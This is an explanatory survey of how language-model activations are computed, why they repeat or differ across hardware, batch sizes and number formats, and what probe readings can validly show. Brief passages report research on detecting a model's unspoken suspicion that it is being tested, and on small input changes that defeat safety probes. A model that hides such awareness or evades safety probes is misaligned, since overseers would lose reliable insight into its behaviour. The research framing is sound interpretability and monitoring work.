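# Internal activation readings as evidence about the state of a language model

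## What an activation reading is and what it could be evidence of

A large language model is a program that continues text. It calculates how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far, and a separate step picks one using these probabilities. The calculation then repeats on the slightly longer text. The model calculates the probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results are long lists of numbers that researchers call activations.

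An activation reading is any score, label or description that someone computes from those numbers. Researchers have built readings that are supposed to show whether a model represents a sentence as true, whether it is about to refuse a request, or whether it takes a conversation for a safety test. Readings are appealing partly because they are repeatable. A model asked the same question five times may give five different answers, while its activations on the question itself come out nearly the same every time. But a repeatable reading can still measure the wrong thing, so any reading should be checked both for whether it repeats and for whether it measures what it is named for.

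### One prompt, from text to next word

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents act differently from run to run, uses the prompt "refund order please" with invented numbers small enough to check by hand. These three words are enough to show where each step of a language model's computation happens.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Here each word is one token, so the prompt has three token positions. The model looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position. Leaving out some rescaling, Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes them like this:

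h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + feedforward(h′)

Attention brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward step processes each position separately. Each layer adds to the vector at each position rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running total, from the first layer to the last, the residual stream. An activation is the value of that vector at one layer and one position.

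Attention amounts to a weighted average. In one toy calculation, the last position, "please", puts 44.0% of its weight on "order", 30.9% on "refund" and 25.1% on itself. A mask blocks attention to later positions, so the vector at "order" depends only on "refund order" and would be the same whatever the customer wrote next.

After the last layer, the toy vector at "please" is (1.0, 0.5). A real one has thousands of numbers. The model compares this vector with a stored vector for each entry in the vocabulary. The stored vector for "lookup_order" is (2.0, 1.0), so its raw score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities that sum to one.

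| Candidate token | Raw score | Probability | Stretch of the line from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.5 | 0.637 | 0 to 0.637 |
| escalate_case | 1.35 | 0.202 | 0.637 to 0.839 |
| ask_clarify | 1.0 | 0.142 | 0.839 to 0.981 |
| deny_request | −1.0 | 0.019 | 0.981 to 1 |

That completes the forward pass, and none of its steps are random. A standard network applies the same multiplications and sums in the same order each time. Hydari and Iqbal stress that it does not try out random lines of reasoning. Some training methods add noise, but software switches them off when the model is in use.

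Chance enters with the pick. The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token in whose stretch the number falls. A draw of 0.70 selects "escalate_case", although "lookup_order" was three times as probable. Even this step is deterministic once the random number is on the table: *Heads or Tails* (2025) models the sampler as a fixed function of two things, the next-token probabilities and the random number. Write *u* for that number, and the whole process fits in four lines:

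h = f(tokens, weights, numerical setup)

reading = r(h)

probabilities = p(h)

next token = s(probabilities, u)

Only the last line contains *u*. The activation comes before the draw, and so does any reading that is a fixed calculation on the activation.

The third argument of *f*, the numerical setup, is included because rounding can differ with the chip, the software and the other requests that a server processes in the same batch. *Conditional probing* (2021) leaves this argument out and defines a representation as a deterministic function of the token sequence, which is an idealisation on real hardware. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that the word "input" can hide this dependence. If the whole batch counts as the input, the server may be deterministic even though a user who sees only one prompt gets different results on different days.

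### Computed quantities and samples

The common comparison between deterministic activations and random outputs is lopsided, because the next-token probabilities come from the same forward pass as the activations and are just as repeatable. Aboulalaâ describes the network as a deterministic map whose output is a probability distribution, with the draw from that distribution as a further step. The relevant contrast is therefore between a quantity the model computes and a sample from it. For example, the table gives the toy agent's probability of escalating as 0.202, a stable figure that can be used without any theory about what the vector means.

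If a study finds that an activation reading is steadier than a single sampled answer, some of that steadiness comes from avoiding sampling noise rather than from looking inside the model. When "yes" has a probability of 0.637, a single sample gives something else more than a third of the time. A hundred samples estimate the probability with a standard error of about five percentage points, while the forward pass computes it directly.

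Output probabilities are harder to use for longer answers. A refusal can be worded in many ways, and Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible twenty-token sequences for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all the sequences that amount to a refusal, so researchers have to sample answers or find an activation that predicts a refusal early. That seems a good reason to want activation readings, but only as a way to save computation.

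Even when a model's output probabilities are perfectly repeatable, they need interpreting, just as activation readings do. A probability of 0.7 on a token estimates how often that token follows such a text, and Aboulalaâ warns against treating it as a degree of belief in what the sentence asserts. A model can estimate these frequencies very well and still give a falsehood high probability because it is a plausible continuation of the text.

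Sampling also affects later activations, because each sampled token becomes part of the text the model processes. If the sampler picks "escalate_case", that token is added at position four, and the model computes a new vector there. If another run picks "lookup_order" instead, every activation from position four onward may differ. The function *f* is still deterministic, but one of its arguments now includes the results of earlier draws. The sampler doesn't affect activations at prompt positions, but activations at generated positions repeat across runs only if the generated text does.

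A researcher can make a reading repeatable in three ways. The first is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so nothing is drawn at random. The second is to control the random numbers. Hydari and Iqbal give a demonstration in which two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small older model, should write identical text on an ordinary processor when both use the same pseudo-random stream. The third is to let the model write freely and then feed the finished text back through it. This re-encoding takes little compute because the mask allows a single forward pass to produce the vectors at all positions. It makes the reading repeatable only for that text. A claim about readings of the model's answers in general still needs many answers, with sampling error as in any survey.

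A reading can be repeatable without being evidence of what the model believes. A hash function, for example, turns any text into a short string of characters and always produces the same string for the same text. A hash of the prompt repeats perfectly on any machine, which activations do not, but it contains no information about the model's beliefs.

In the technical sense of "information", activations contain no more information about a text's meaning than a collision-free hash of the text does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a model's word vectors hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Processing the sentence cannot add information about the property, and it loses none if different sentences never end up with the same vectors. The same reasoning applies to a hash without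 collisions. Unlike a hash, activations can be arranged so that simple arithmetic recovers the property, and they can play a part in producing the model's output. A researcher has to show both by some means other than running the model twice.

### Four words that are easy to mix up

A bathroom scale that always shows three kilograms too much will show 73 kg every time a 70 kg person steps on it.

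A computation is *deterministic* if the same input on the same machine in the same environment gives the same result every time. *Reproducibility* across machines is a stricter requirement, because a computation can repeat exactly on one graphics chip and still give different last digits on another model of chip. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model whose training outsiders can check step by step, and for that purpose it requires the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware. In the scale example, a second scale would also have to show 73, to the last decimal place.

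*Reliability* is a term from psychological testing, and means that a measurement stays consistent when things that shouldn't matter change. The person on the scale still sees 73 after shifting their feet or moving the scale to another flat floor. For language models, there are many such things. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) names system prompts, context windows, retrieval settings and tool availability, among others, and asks that any measuring protocol specify its conditions. Repeating a deterministic reading on one prompt does little to establish reliability, because a thousand identical runs amount to one observation. If a score changes when "refund order please" becomes "please refund order", the reading is an unreliable measure of what the customer wants, even if each wording gets the same score on every run.

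*Validity* is whether the number means what people take it to mean. The scale is deterministic and reliable, but it gives the wrong weight. Validity belongs to a particular use or interpretation of the number, so the scale can still be valid for finding out which of two people is heavier, since the error is the same for both, even though it is invalid for dosing a drug.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, applies this to probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on activations to predict a label. Let *T* be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it complains about it, and let *N* be the same for the food. Compare two scores:

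s₁ = T

s₂ = T + 0.5N

Under s₂, reviews with good service score 1 or 1.5 and reviews with bad service score 0 or 0.5. Every good-service review still outranks every bad-service one, so s₁ and s₂ both have a perfect AUROC. AUROC, the usual accuracy measure for probes, is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. But rewriting only the remarks about food changes s₂ and not s₁, because s₁ measures opinions of the service and s₂ measures a mixture of opinions about service and food. Accuracy tests based on ranking can't detect this difference. Klein found trained probes that behave like s₂ when praise for food and praise for service occurred together in the training data.

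An activation reading can be valid without being deterministic, just as a thermometer that fluctuates by a tenth of a degree still measures temperature. Small numerical differences between runs would be a nuisance, but eliminating them would not make an invalid reading valid.

### What repeats, and what it is about

Philosophers separate the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines the vehicle as the internal symbol, signal or aspect of activity whose function is to encode something, and the content as the external condition it represents. In a printed weather report, the vehicle is the ink and the content is tomorrow's rain. Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to confuse a fact about a pattern of numbers with a claim about what the pattern represents.

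In the toy prompt, the vector (1.0, 0.5) is a candidate vehicle, and its content might be that a customer wants money back. Determinism concerns only the vehicle, so two laboratories could get exactly the same vector and still disagree completely about what it represents.

Experiments can also separate a vehicle from its meaning. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, took activations from one small model, translated them with a trained network and inserted them into another model as it wrote. For one of three pairs of models, this pulled the second model's text towards the source question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the activation was unrelated. The effect is weak, and the question itself did not always transfer even when the activation affected the text. For example, a question about the number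 of wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore reports the transfer of a vehicle and makes no claim about meaning.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses "state" to mean what a language model's activation vectors encode. A transformer has one such vector per token position at each layer, so a text of 100 tokens in a model with 50 layers has 5,000 of them, whereas the word "state" suggests a single lasting condition, like a person's mood. With the weights and the numerical setup fixed, each vector depends only on the text up to its position. Software keeps some intermediate results in memory between tokens, but only to save work, since the model could recompute them from the text.

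A sentence like "the model suspects a test" is incomplete unless it specifies a text and a position, or an average over positions. Two conversations with the same model have separate states. Everything in a state, in this sense, comes from the weights and the text so far, including any instructions the user cannot see.

### From "the information is there" to "the model believes it"

A reading can support claims of very different strength. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example to explain which claims each kind of evidence supports. Suppose a score computed from activations is high when a model goes on to refuse a request and low when it complies.

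The weakest claim is that information about refusal is present. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the standard comparisons: smoke carries information about fire, and thermometers carry information about temperature. Formally, the information that a state *R* carries about a feature *z* is

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

where *H* measures uncertainty, so *I* is the amount by which knowing *z* reduces uncertainty about *R*, and the other way round. A probe that predicts refusals on fresh prompts establishes this much. On Joshi and colleagues' account it allows a researcher to say that refusal is decodable from the layer. It does not allow the statement that the layer computes refusal, since something earlier, say a representation of weapons, might cause both the activation pattern and the refusal.

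A stronger claim is that the model *uses* the information. To support it, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink the printer had in stock. For a driver, the map represents only the streets, because the driver's route depends only on them. Yetman proposes four conditions that together suffice for a state to represent a feature: it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A successful intervention on refusal is partial evidence of such a representation. It shows that a change at this place alters refusals under the tested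 conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.

A rival set of criteria, which Harding proposed in 2023, requires that a representation be capable of being wrong. Yetman drops this requirement, arguing that an inaccurate map can still get a driver around if the errors lie off the route. Whether or not the requirement is right, cases of error are useful for testing a reading. If the model has a fact wrong, a reading of what the model represents should match the model's mistake, and a reading that matches the truth instead is measuring something else.

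The next claim is that the reading predicts behaviour. On familiar prompts this adds little, because a correlation is enough for prediction and the model may not use the information at all. The claim is stronger if it covers prompts unlike those the researcher used to build the reading, such as prompts with a new trick for getting round refusals. Joshi and colleagues describe two recurring problems here. Some accurate probes find directions that don't reliably steer the model, and removing some components suppresses a behaviour on the test set but not reliably on other data.

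Determinism lets researchers rerun the same forward pass with only one activation changed, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. If the model refuses only in the changed run, the change caused the refusal for that prompt. Joshi and colleagues accept this inference for the single forward pass but deny that it extends to other inputs without a model of the underlying mechanism.

The strongest claims are that the model believes, intends or feels something. Researchers have treated belief most carefully. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), beliefs differ from other representations in having truth as their standard, so a false belief is defective. A model writing a story, by contrast, may represent Paris as the capital of Italy without making a mistake. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) accordingly sets four conditions for a belief representation. The supposed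 beliefs must be largely true (*accuracy*) and fit together (*coherence*), the same kind of representation must serve across subjects (*uniformity*), and it must drive what the model does (*use*). Coherence alone is weak evidence of belief, since many structures in the activations can be expected to satisfy it approximately.

Meeting Yetman's four conditions would not show that a model has intentions or feelings. The conditions cover only states that are meant to match the world, which excludes intentions because they are meant to change it. The conditions also don't require consciousness, so a state could meet all four whether or not the model feels anything.

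Nobody can check a reading of belief against the belief itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this about their method, which trains a language model to describe activations in words. They used it to look for cases where Anthropic's model Claude suspects a test without saying so, and checked whether the readings changed as expected. Suspicion appeared in the readings more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often after the researchers rewrote test inputs to be more realistic. They conclude that the method can identify unspoken awareness of being tested. Taken alone, though, this pattern would also appear if the readings tracked how artificial a text is. Artificiality is a property of the text, and registering it is only a step towards a belief about the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for general readers, adopts the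 strongest interpretation and describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts".

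## Whether the forward pass gives the same numbers twice

If the tokens and weights are fixed, only the numerical setup can change an activation. On one machine with one batch size, activations nearly always repeat to the last bit. When the batch size, chip or number format changes, rounding usually makes them differ slightly. These differences are small compared with the effect of adding a short instruction to the prompt, but they can change the text a model writes.

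### Why the order of a sum matters

A floating-point number, the usual computer format for fractions, keeps a limited number of significant digits and an exponent for the scale. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250, because the exact answer of 1253.4 doesn't fit. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, has a more extreme example. Here 1e20 means a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

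(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

On the first line, 0.1 is too small to change any digit the computer keeps for 1e20, so the addition loses it. On the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. The same article adds up eight numbers whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 random orders, and gets 102 different answers, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

Language models usually run in much coarser formats. BF16, a common choice, keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one, compared with 10 in FP16 and 23 in FP32. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 are added in two different orders. Adding the small numbers first gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027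 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

Every layer of a language model computes sums with thousands of terms, using the rounded results of the layer before. Adding the terms in a different order in one early layer can therefore affect every later layer.

### How batch size changes the order

Most language models run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work in parallel. To add up a long list, a GPU can give each core part of the list and then combine the partial sums. Some GPU programs combine them with atomic adds, in which each core adds its part to the total as it finishes. The cores finish in an unpredictable order, so the total can vary between runs. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model's forward pass contains no operation that needs atomic adds, although this is a popular explanation for varying results. The lab's test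 script multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result is identical.

The order of addition depends on the batch size, which is how much work from different users' requests the server processes together. If the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums from start to finish. If the batch is small, that would leave cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores, and the partial sums combine in a different order. The lab multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by another matrix, then did the same with the first row alone. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in sums whose individual terms reach a million. Each result repeats exactly when the script runs again.

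A calculation is *batch-invariant* if a text's results do not depend on how many other texts the computer processes with it. Standard kernels give the same result every time for the same batch, but they are not batch-invariant. Batch size changes with server load, so the same prompt can produce different numbers at different times.

To measure the effect, the lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers shared their first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The test covered only one prompt and one model, but this result is good evidence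 that the diagnosis is right.

Fixing the order slows inference. A server with one GPU and a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the default software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. Batch-invariant matrix multiplication alone was about 20% slower than the standard library's.

Newer systems have reduced this slowdown. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a very large Chinese model, describes using batch-invariant kernels throughout the system, with negligible overhead when the model generates text. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, have batch-invariant modes, and *Detent* (2026) presents a way to achieve batch invariance at close to normal speed.

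Another option is to keep the ordinary kernels and fix the shape of the batch. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) does this by padding requests to set lengths, so that changing the other requests in a batch doesn't affect the arithmetic for the request being repeated. When the other requests changed, the repeated request produced the same greedy answer in every comparison, up from 52.59% with ordinary batching. The main version of the method also ran more than twice as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. A researcher who controls the GPU can get much the same benefit by running every text in a batch of the same size and shape.

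Parallel hardware can produce results that don't depend on batch size. Bryngelson (2026), in *Apple Neural Engine*, reverse-engineered the accelerator in Apple's chips and tested an M1. The accelerator's output was identical to the last bit across repeated runs, fresh processes and recompiled programs. A row of data gave the same result alone, at each of the 16 positions in a batch of 16, and in batches of up to 128. Changing the order of addition from (a + b) + c to a + (b + c) still changed about 31% of the results, typically by one unit in the last digit. The engine is batch-invariant because the compiled program fixes that order. These tests used single operations and small networks, so they don't establish the same for a whole language model. The newer M5 also appears to round some sums differently from the M1, so batch invariance on one chip doesn't guarantee agreement between chips.

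### When identical runs disagree

A forward pass can occasionally give different numbers on the same machine. Qi and colleagues ran one prompt through an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on an H100, a common data-centre GPU, with a batch size of one and greedy decoding. Four runs of one method produced two different texts. They traced the problem to the attention code in NVIDIA's cuDNN library, which their software used by default. At the 280th generated token, one candidate's raw score was 24.5 instead of 24.625, the smallest possible difference in BF16 at that size, and this changed which token ranked first.

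*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports the same fault on a GH200, a related NVIDIA chip. A rerun in the same process matched exactly at only 30% of token positions. The determinism setting in PyTorch, the library that ran the model, didn't help. Turning off cuDNN attention raised the match to 100%, even across separate processes and machines, without slowing decoding.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that atomic adds are also still used in some kernels for integer-quantized models, whose weights are stored as small integers to save memory. These kernels have to convert the integers back to fractions before multiplying. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave repeatable results in the AWQ format, and also in the GPTQ format when it ran with a kernel named Marlin. With Marlin switched off, vLLM ran the GPTQ model with a different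 kernel that uses atomic adds, and repeated runs diverged. Knowing the model and its quantization format is therefore not enough to tell whether a reading will repeat. Running the same input several times and comparing the bits is an easy way to check.

### Which settings have to match

Apart from these integer kernels, Cankaya got exact matches with unmodified software and no determinism settings when runs used the same GPU product, software versions, attention code, weight format, kernels, batch size, and division of the model among GPUs. Separate cards of the same product matched each other. Prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. Several mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, also gave exact matches with contexts of about 120,000 tokens.

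Most of the direct evidence on activations comes from Hugging Face Transformers, a library that gives access to a model's internals. vLLM's public interface provides only output log-probabilities. If those match exactly between runs over many tokens, the activations very probably match too, but this evidence is indirect.

Placing different layers on different GPUs made no difference, because the GPUs only pass finished activations along. Moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, also made no difference. But moving from CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 changed the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 1–5%, measured as the length of the difference relative to the length of the vector. The error grew through the layers. Cankaya attributes it to a change in which matrix-multiplication kernels the library selects. A shift of this size could change a probe's classification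 if the score was already close to the threshold.

Cankaya also ran one prompt of 1,134 tokens ten times on each of seven GPU products. On each product, the ten runs gave identical hidden states. The distances between products were as follows, with those that agreed exactly grouped together:

| | A100 (two versions) | A40 | H100 (two versions) and H200 | L40S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (two versions) | 0 | 0.496 | 0.526 | 0.450 |
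| A40 | 0.496 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.576 |
| H100 (two versions) and H200 | 0.526 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.456 |
| L40S | 0.450 | 0.576 | 0.456 | 0 |

These are absolute distances, so they are better for telling which chips' results match than for judging how serious a mismatch is. The A100 and A40 give different results even though both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, so a report needs to name the exact product.

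When the model processed a whole prompt in one pass, changing the batch size altered the results for short prompts but not for those above about 4,000 tokens. A long prompt already keeps the chip fully busy, so adding more texts no longer changes the choice of kernel. Batch size therefore matters most to people who read activations from short texts, such as single sentences. When the model generated text one token at a time, neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results, but this became rarer as the text grew. The words in the other texts in the batch never affected the results.

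Cankaya roughly ranks the sources of numerical difference by size:

1. the number format and quantization
2. the attention implementation
3. the GPU product
4. everything else, including batch size, splitting individual layers among GPUs, and whether the model processes a text in one pass or token by token

Each mismatch can be compared with the ordinary difference between an A100 and an H100. In one-pass processing, switching between two 4-bit weight formats produced a difference 26.7 times as large as the one between the chips, and switching the attention implementation produced a difference 10.5 times as large. For batch size, the ratio was 1.08, so a batch-size mismatch was practically undetectable when the chips also differed.

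The strongest evidence that these differences are systematic is that Cankaya's emulator reproduces them on an ordinary processor, without a GPU. It copies each rounding step of NVIDIA's A100, L40, L40S and H100. This requires knowing the order in which each kernel adds numbers, how each chip cuts off surplus digits, and the exact output of the chips' approximate functions. For one of these functions, an exponential, the emulator uses a four-gigabyte table covering every possible input.

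In the attention block of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the emulator matched all 71 million intermediate values for a text of 4,000 tokens. It also matched a pass through all 36 layers on an A100. It failed in one case, a 100-token text on the H100, where the standard library used a proprietary kernel that the emulator doesn't cover. The emulator got 37.9% of the values from one matrix multiplication wrong in that case. Rounding differences that look like noise can still generally be calculated in advance from the numerical setup.

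### How small differences change the text

Yuan and colleagues tested how much greedy answers depend on the setup by running four models in 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was trained to reason at length before answering. On the MATH500 maths problems, over 90% of its answers differed somewhere between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

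In their tests, the same model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of contest problems, varied between configurations with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. Changing the configuration alters most of the wording, but many of the differences cancel out in an average score.

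In one example, the probability of the next token being "know" was 49.75% under one configuration, and the probability of "have" was 43.91%. Under another configuration, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each case, and the rest of the answer depended on that word. The probability of "know" also differed by about three percentage points between the configurations, so using output probabilities instead of activations does not avoid the problem.

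Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the condition for such a switch exactly. Let *z*(*v*) be the raw score of token *v* in one setup, Δ*z*(*v*) the change in that score in another, and *v*₁ the leading token. A different token wins if and only if, for some *v*,

Δz(v) − Δz(v₁) > z(v₁) − z(v)

In words, some rival has to gain more on the leader than the gap between them.

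The researchers compared BF16 with FP16 on the same GPU. Each format gave identical results when repeated, but 49–100% of greedy answers differed between the two formats, depending on the model and the task. The researchers also measured how far the hidden states of a small model, TinyLlama, drifted apart between the formats. The hidden states differed on every prompt, by about as much where the text stayed the same as where it changed. However, the median gap between the top two tokens was near zero where the texts diverged and about 5.9 where they agreed. Identical text is therefore poor evidence of identical activations, because the activations may have changed just as much without any token being close enough to switch.

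The texts differ after a switch, so a fair test of rounding has to feed the same tokens to both setups, as Cankaya did when comparing activations during generation.

Higher precision reduces these differences but does not eliminate them. Yuan and colleagues propose a method called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but does the arithmetic in FP32. In their tests, fewer than 3.4% of answers then diverged, and the method used 34% less memory than full FP32. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on an A100, an L40S and an H100. In plain BF16, 31–100% of problems produced different greedy text on at least one pair of GPUs, depending on the model and the task. LayerCast cut this to about half a percent at most. The exact gap between the top two tokens still differed between GPUs at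 more than 95% of positions, although FP32 made the differences thousands of times smaller.

Cooper and colleagues also found that increasing the precision never eliminates switches completely. At about 1% of positions, the top two raw scores differ by less than 0.1, which makes the leading token at most about 10% more probable than the second. For gaps near zero, the share of positions with a gap below a given size is roughly proportional to that size, so making the rounding error ten times smaller makes switches about ten times rarer.

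ReproFuse, the researchers' own method, fixes the order of addition in the linear layers, the matrix multiplications by the model's weights that make up most of the computation. In their tests, these layers gave identical outputs on all three GPUs, and only one problem across the 12 combinations of model and task still gave different text. They traced the remaining difference to the attention step in the first layer, where the H100 departed from the other two by about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Attention still used chip-specific code, and comparisons with the H100 gave exactly equal gaps at only 9.6% of positions. ReproFuse is therefore close to a complete solution for someone who needs the same text, but not yet for someone who needs the same activations to the last bit.

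### How far the activations themselves move

In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) compared a model's last-layer activations while it wrote an answer with those from re-encoding the finished text in a single pass. To keep the data manageable, they used only the 128 largest values in each vector.

Even when both stages ran on the same kind of GPU, the values did not match exactly. In the worst case between two A100 runs, 10 of the 128 largest values were no longer among the largest, and 16 had a different exponent. The two stages probably do their sums in different orders. Re-encoding a text therefore does not exactly reproduce the activations the model computed while writing it.

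Changing the GPU, the number of GPUs or the attention code raised the worst case somewhat, to 28 of 128 exponents differing. Adding a short instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67 of the 128, and using a different model changed at least 125. In these tests, rounding therefore never changed enough exponents to be mistaken for a change of prompt or model.

Large values matched between runs more often than small ones. At the 2,048th generated token, the exponent was identical for 99.2% of the 64 largest values and for 91.5% of all 4,096. Most of the extreme mismatches came from values that cancelled to exactly zero in one run but not the other. A number close to zero can have the wrong exponent but only a tiny absolute error, so these mismatches should hardly affect a reading that takes a weighted sum of the whole vector. Errors in the large values increased moderately with position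 in the text, because later tokens depend on stored results that already contain rounding errors.

The number format had a clear effect here too. When both stages used FP32, the average difference in the digits of the large values was at most 180 units in the last place. When generation used BF16 and the check used FP32, the average difference was at least 27,892 units, over 150 times as much. That is less than half of one BF16 step, about what rounding to the coarser format should produce.

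### What a report has to record

Cankaya lists the information needed to recompute a model's outputs exactly, and the other experiments add several items. The sampling temperature and the random seed are not needed once the tokens are on record. For its activations to be recomputed bit for bit, a report should give:

- The exact token sequence, including the system prompt and anything a chat template inserts. The template for Llama 3.2 adds the current date, and Cooper and colleagues found that experiments running past midnight could show up to 37.6% divergence between GPUs for this reason alone.
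- The exact weights, in the quantized or unquantized format that the model ran in.
- The number format of the arithmetic. Software that nominally uses FP32 may in fact use TF32, an NVIDIA format that rounds inputs to 10 binary digits.
- The exact GPU product.
- The versions of CUDA, PyTorch and the program that ran the model, along with any custom kernels. If the software picks kernels by timing them on the spot, the report needs the choices it made, because Cooper and colleagues found that repeating such a search on the same GPU can give a different answer.
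- The attention implementation, and whether cuDNN attention was on.
- The division of the model among GPUs, both for reading the prompt and for generating text.
- The batch size at every forward pass, together with the padding and the lengths of the other texts. Batch-invariant kernels make this item unnecessary.
- Whether each activation comes from the original generation or from a later pass over the finished text, and whether the software processed that text whole or in pieces.

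## How much rounding differences change a probe's verdict

A probe computes a score from an activation, and its verdict, such as "spam" or "not spam", depends on which side of a threshold the score falls. Rounding can change the activation without changing the verdict. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how often the verdict also changes. When two runs read the same prompt, fewer than 0.1% of verdicts differed. At the 20th generated token, 2.76% differed, almost all in cases where rounding had already led the model to write different text.

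### The condition for a flip

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant *b*:

s = w · h + b

The verdict is "yes" if *s* is positive and "no" if it is negative. Suppose a second run produces *h* + δ, where δ is the rounding noise. The score becomes

s′ = w · (h + δ) + b = s + w · δ

The verdict can change only if *w* · δ has the opposite sign to *s* and is larger in size. Dividing by the length of *w* turns the second requirement into a comparison of two distances:

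|w · δ| / ‖w‖ > |s| / ‖w‖

The left-hand side is how far the noise moves the activation along the probe direction, so noise at right angles to that direction has no effect on the verdict. The right-hand side is the margin, the distance from the activation to the boundary between the two verdicts. The condition has the same form as the one Du and colleagues give for a token switch.

For example, take an activation of length 100 with 4,096 dimensions, and noise of length 1. If the noise is isotropic, meaning that it is equally likely to point in any direction, each dimension gets on average 1/4,096 of its squared length. The typical movement along the probe direction is then

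1 / √4,096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

The probe's verdict would flip about one time in six for an activation 0.016 from the boundary, and less than one time in a thousand for one 0.05 away. If all the noise pointed straight at the boundary, the verdict would flip for any activation within a distance of 1.

Real rounding noise is larger in some directions than in others. Khatri compared it with the activations along their 50 main directions of variation and found that the noise was generally larger where the activations varied more, with a median rank correlation of 0.88. This is expected, since rounding errors grow with the numbers being rounded. A probe that relies on a direction where the activations vary a lot would pick up more than 0.016 of noise, although the two classes may also lie further apart there. So the calculation explains how 1% noise can be harmless, but it can't predict a flip rate.

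Deliberate changes damage a probe's accuracy far more than random ones. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs to safety probes by small amounts chosen to push each score in the wrong direction. The AUROC of the combined score fell to 0.002 or less, meaning that it ranked nearly every pair of positive and negative examples in the wrong order.

### How much noise each format adds

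Khatri tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in FP32, BF16 and FP16. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or ordinary. They read activations at four depths and four token positions (the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens under greedy decoding).

The experiment produced 768 usable probes, some linear and some small neural networks with one or three hidden layers. Khatri trained each one on activations from a single number format at batch size 4, then tested it on activations from the other configurations. Retraining all the probes on the same stored activations with the same random seed gave exactly the same accuracies, so any differences between configurations came from the activations.

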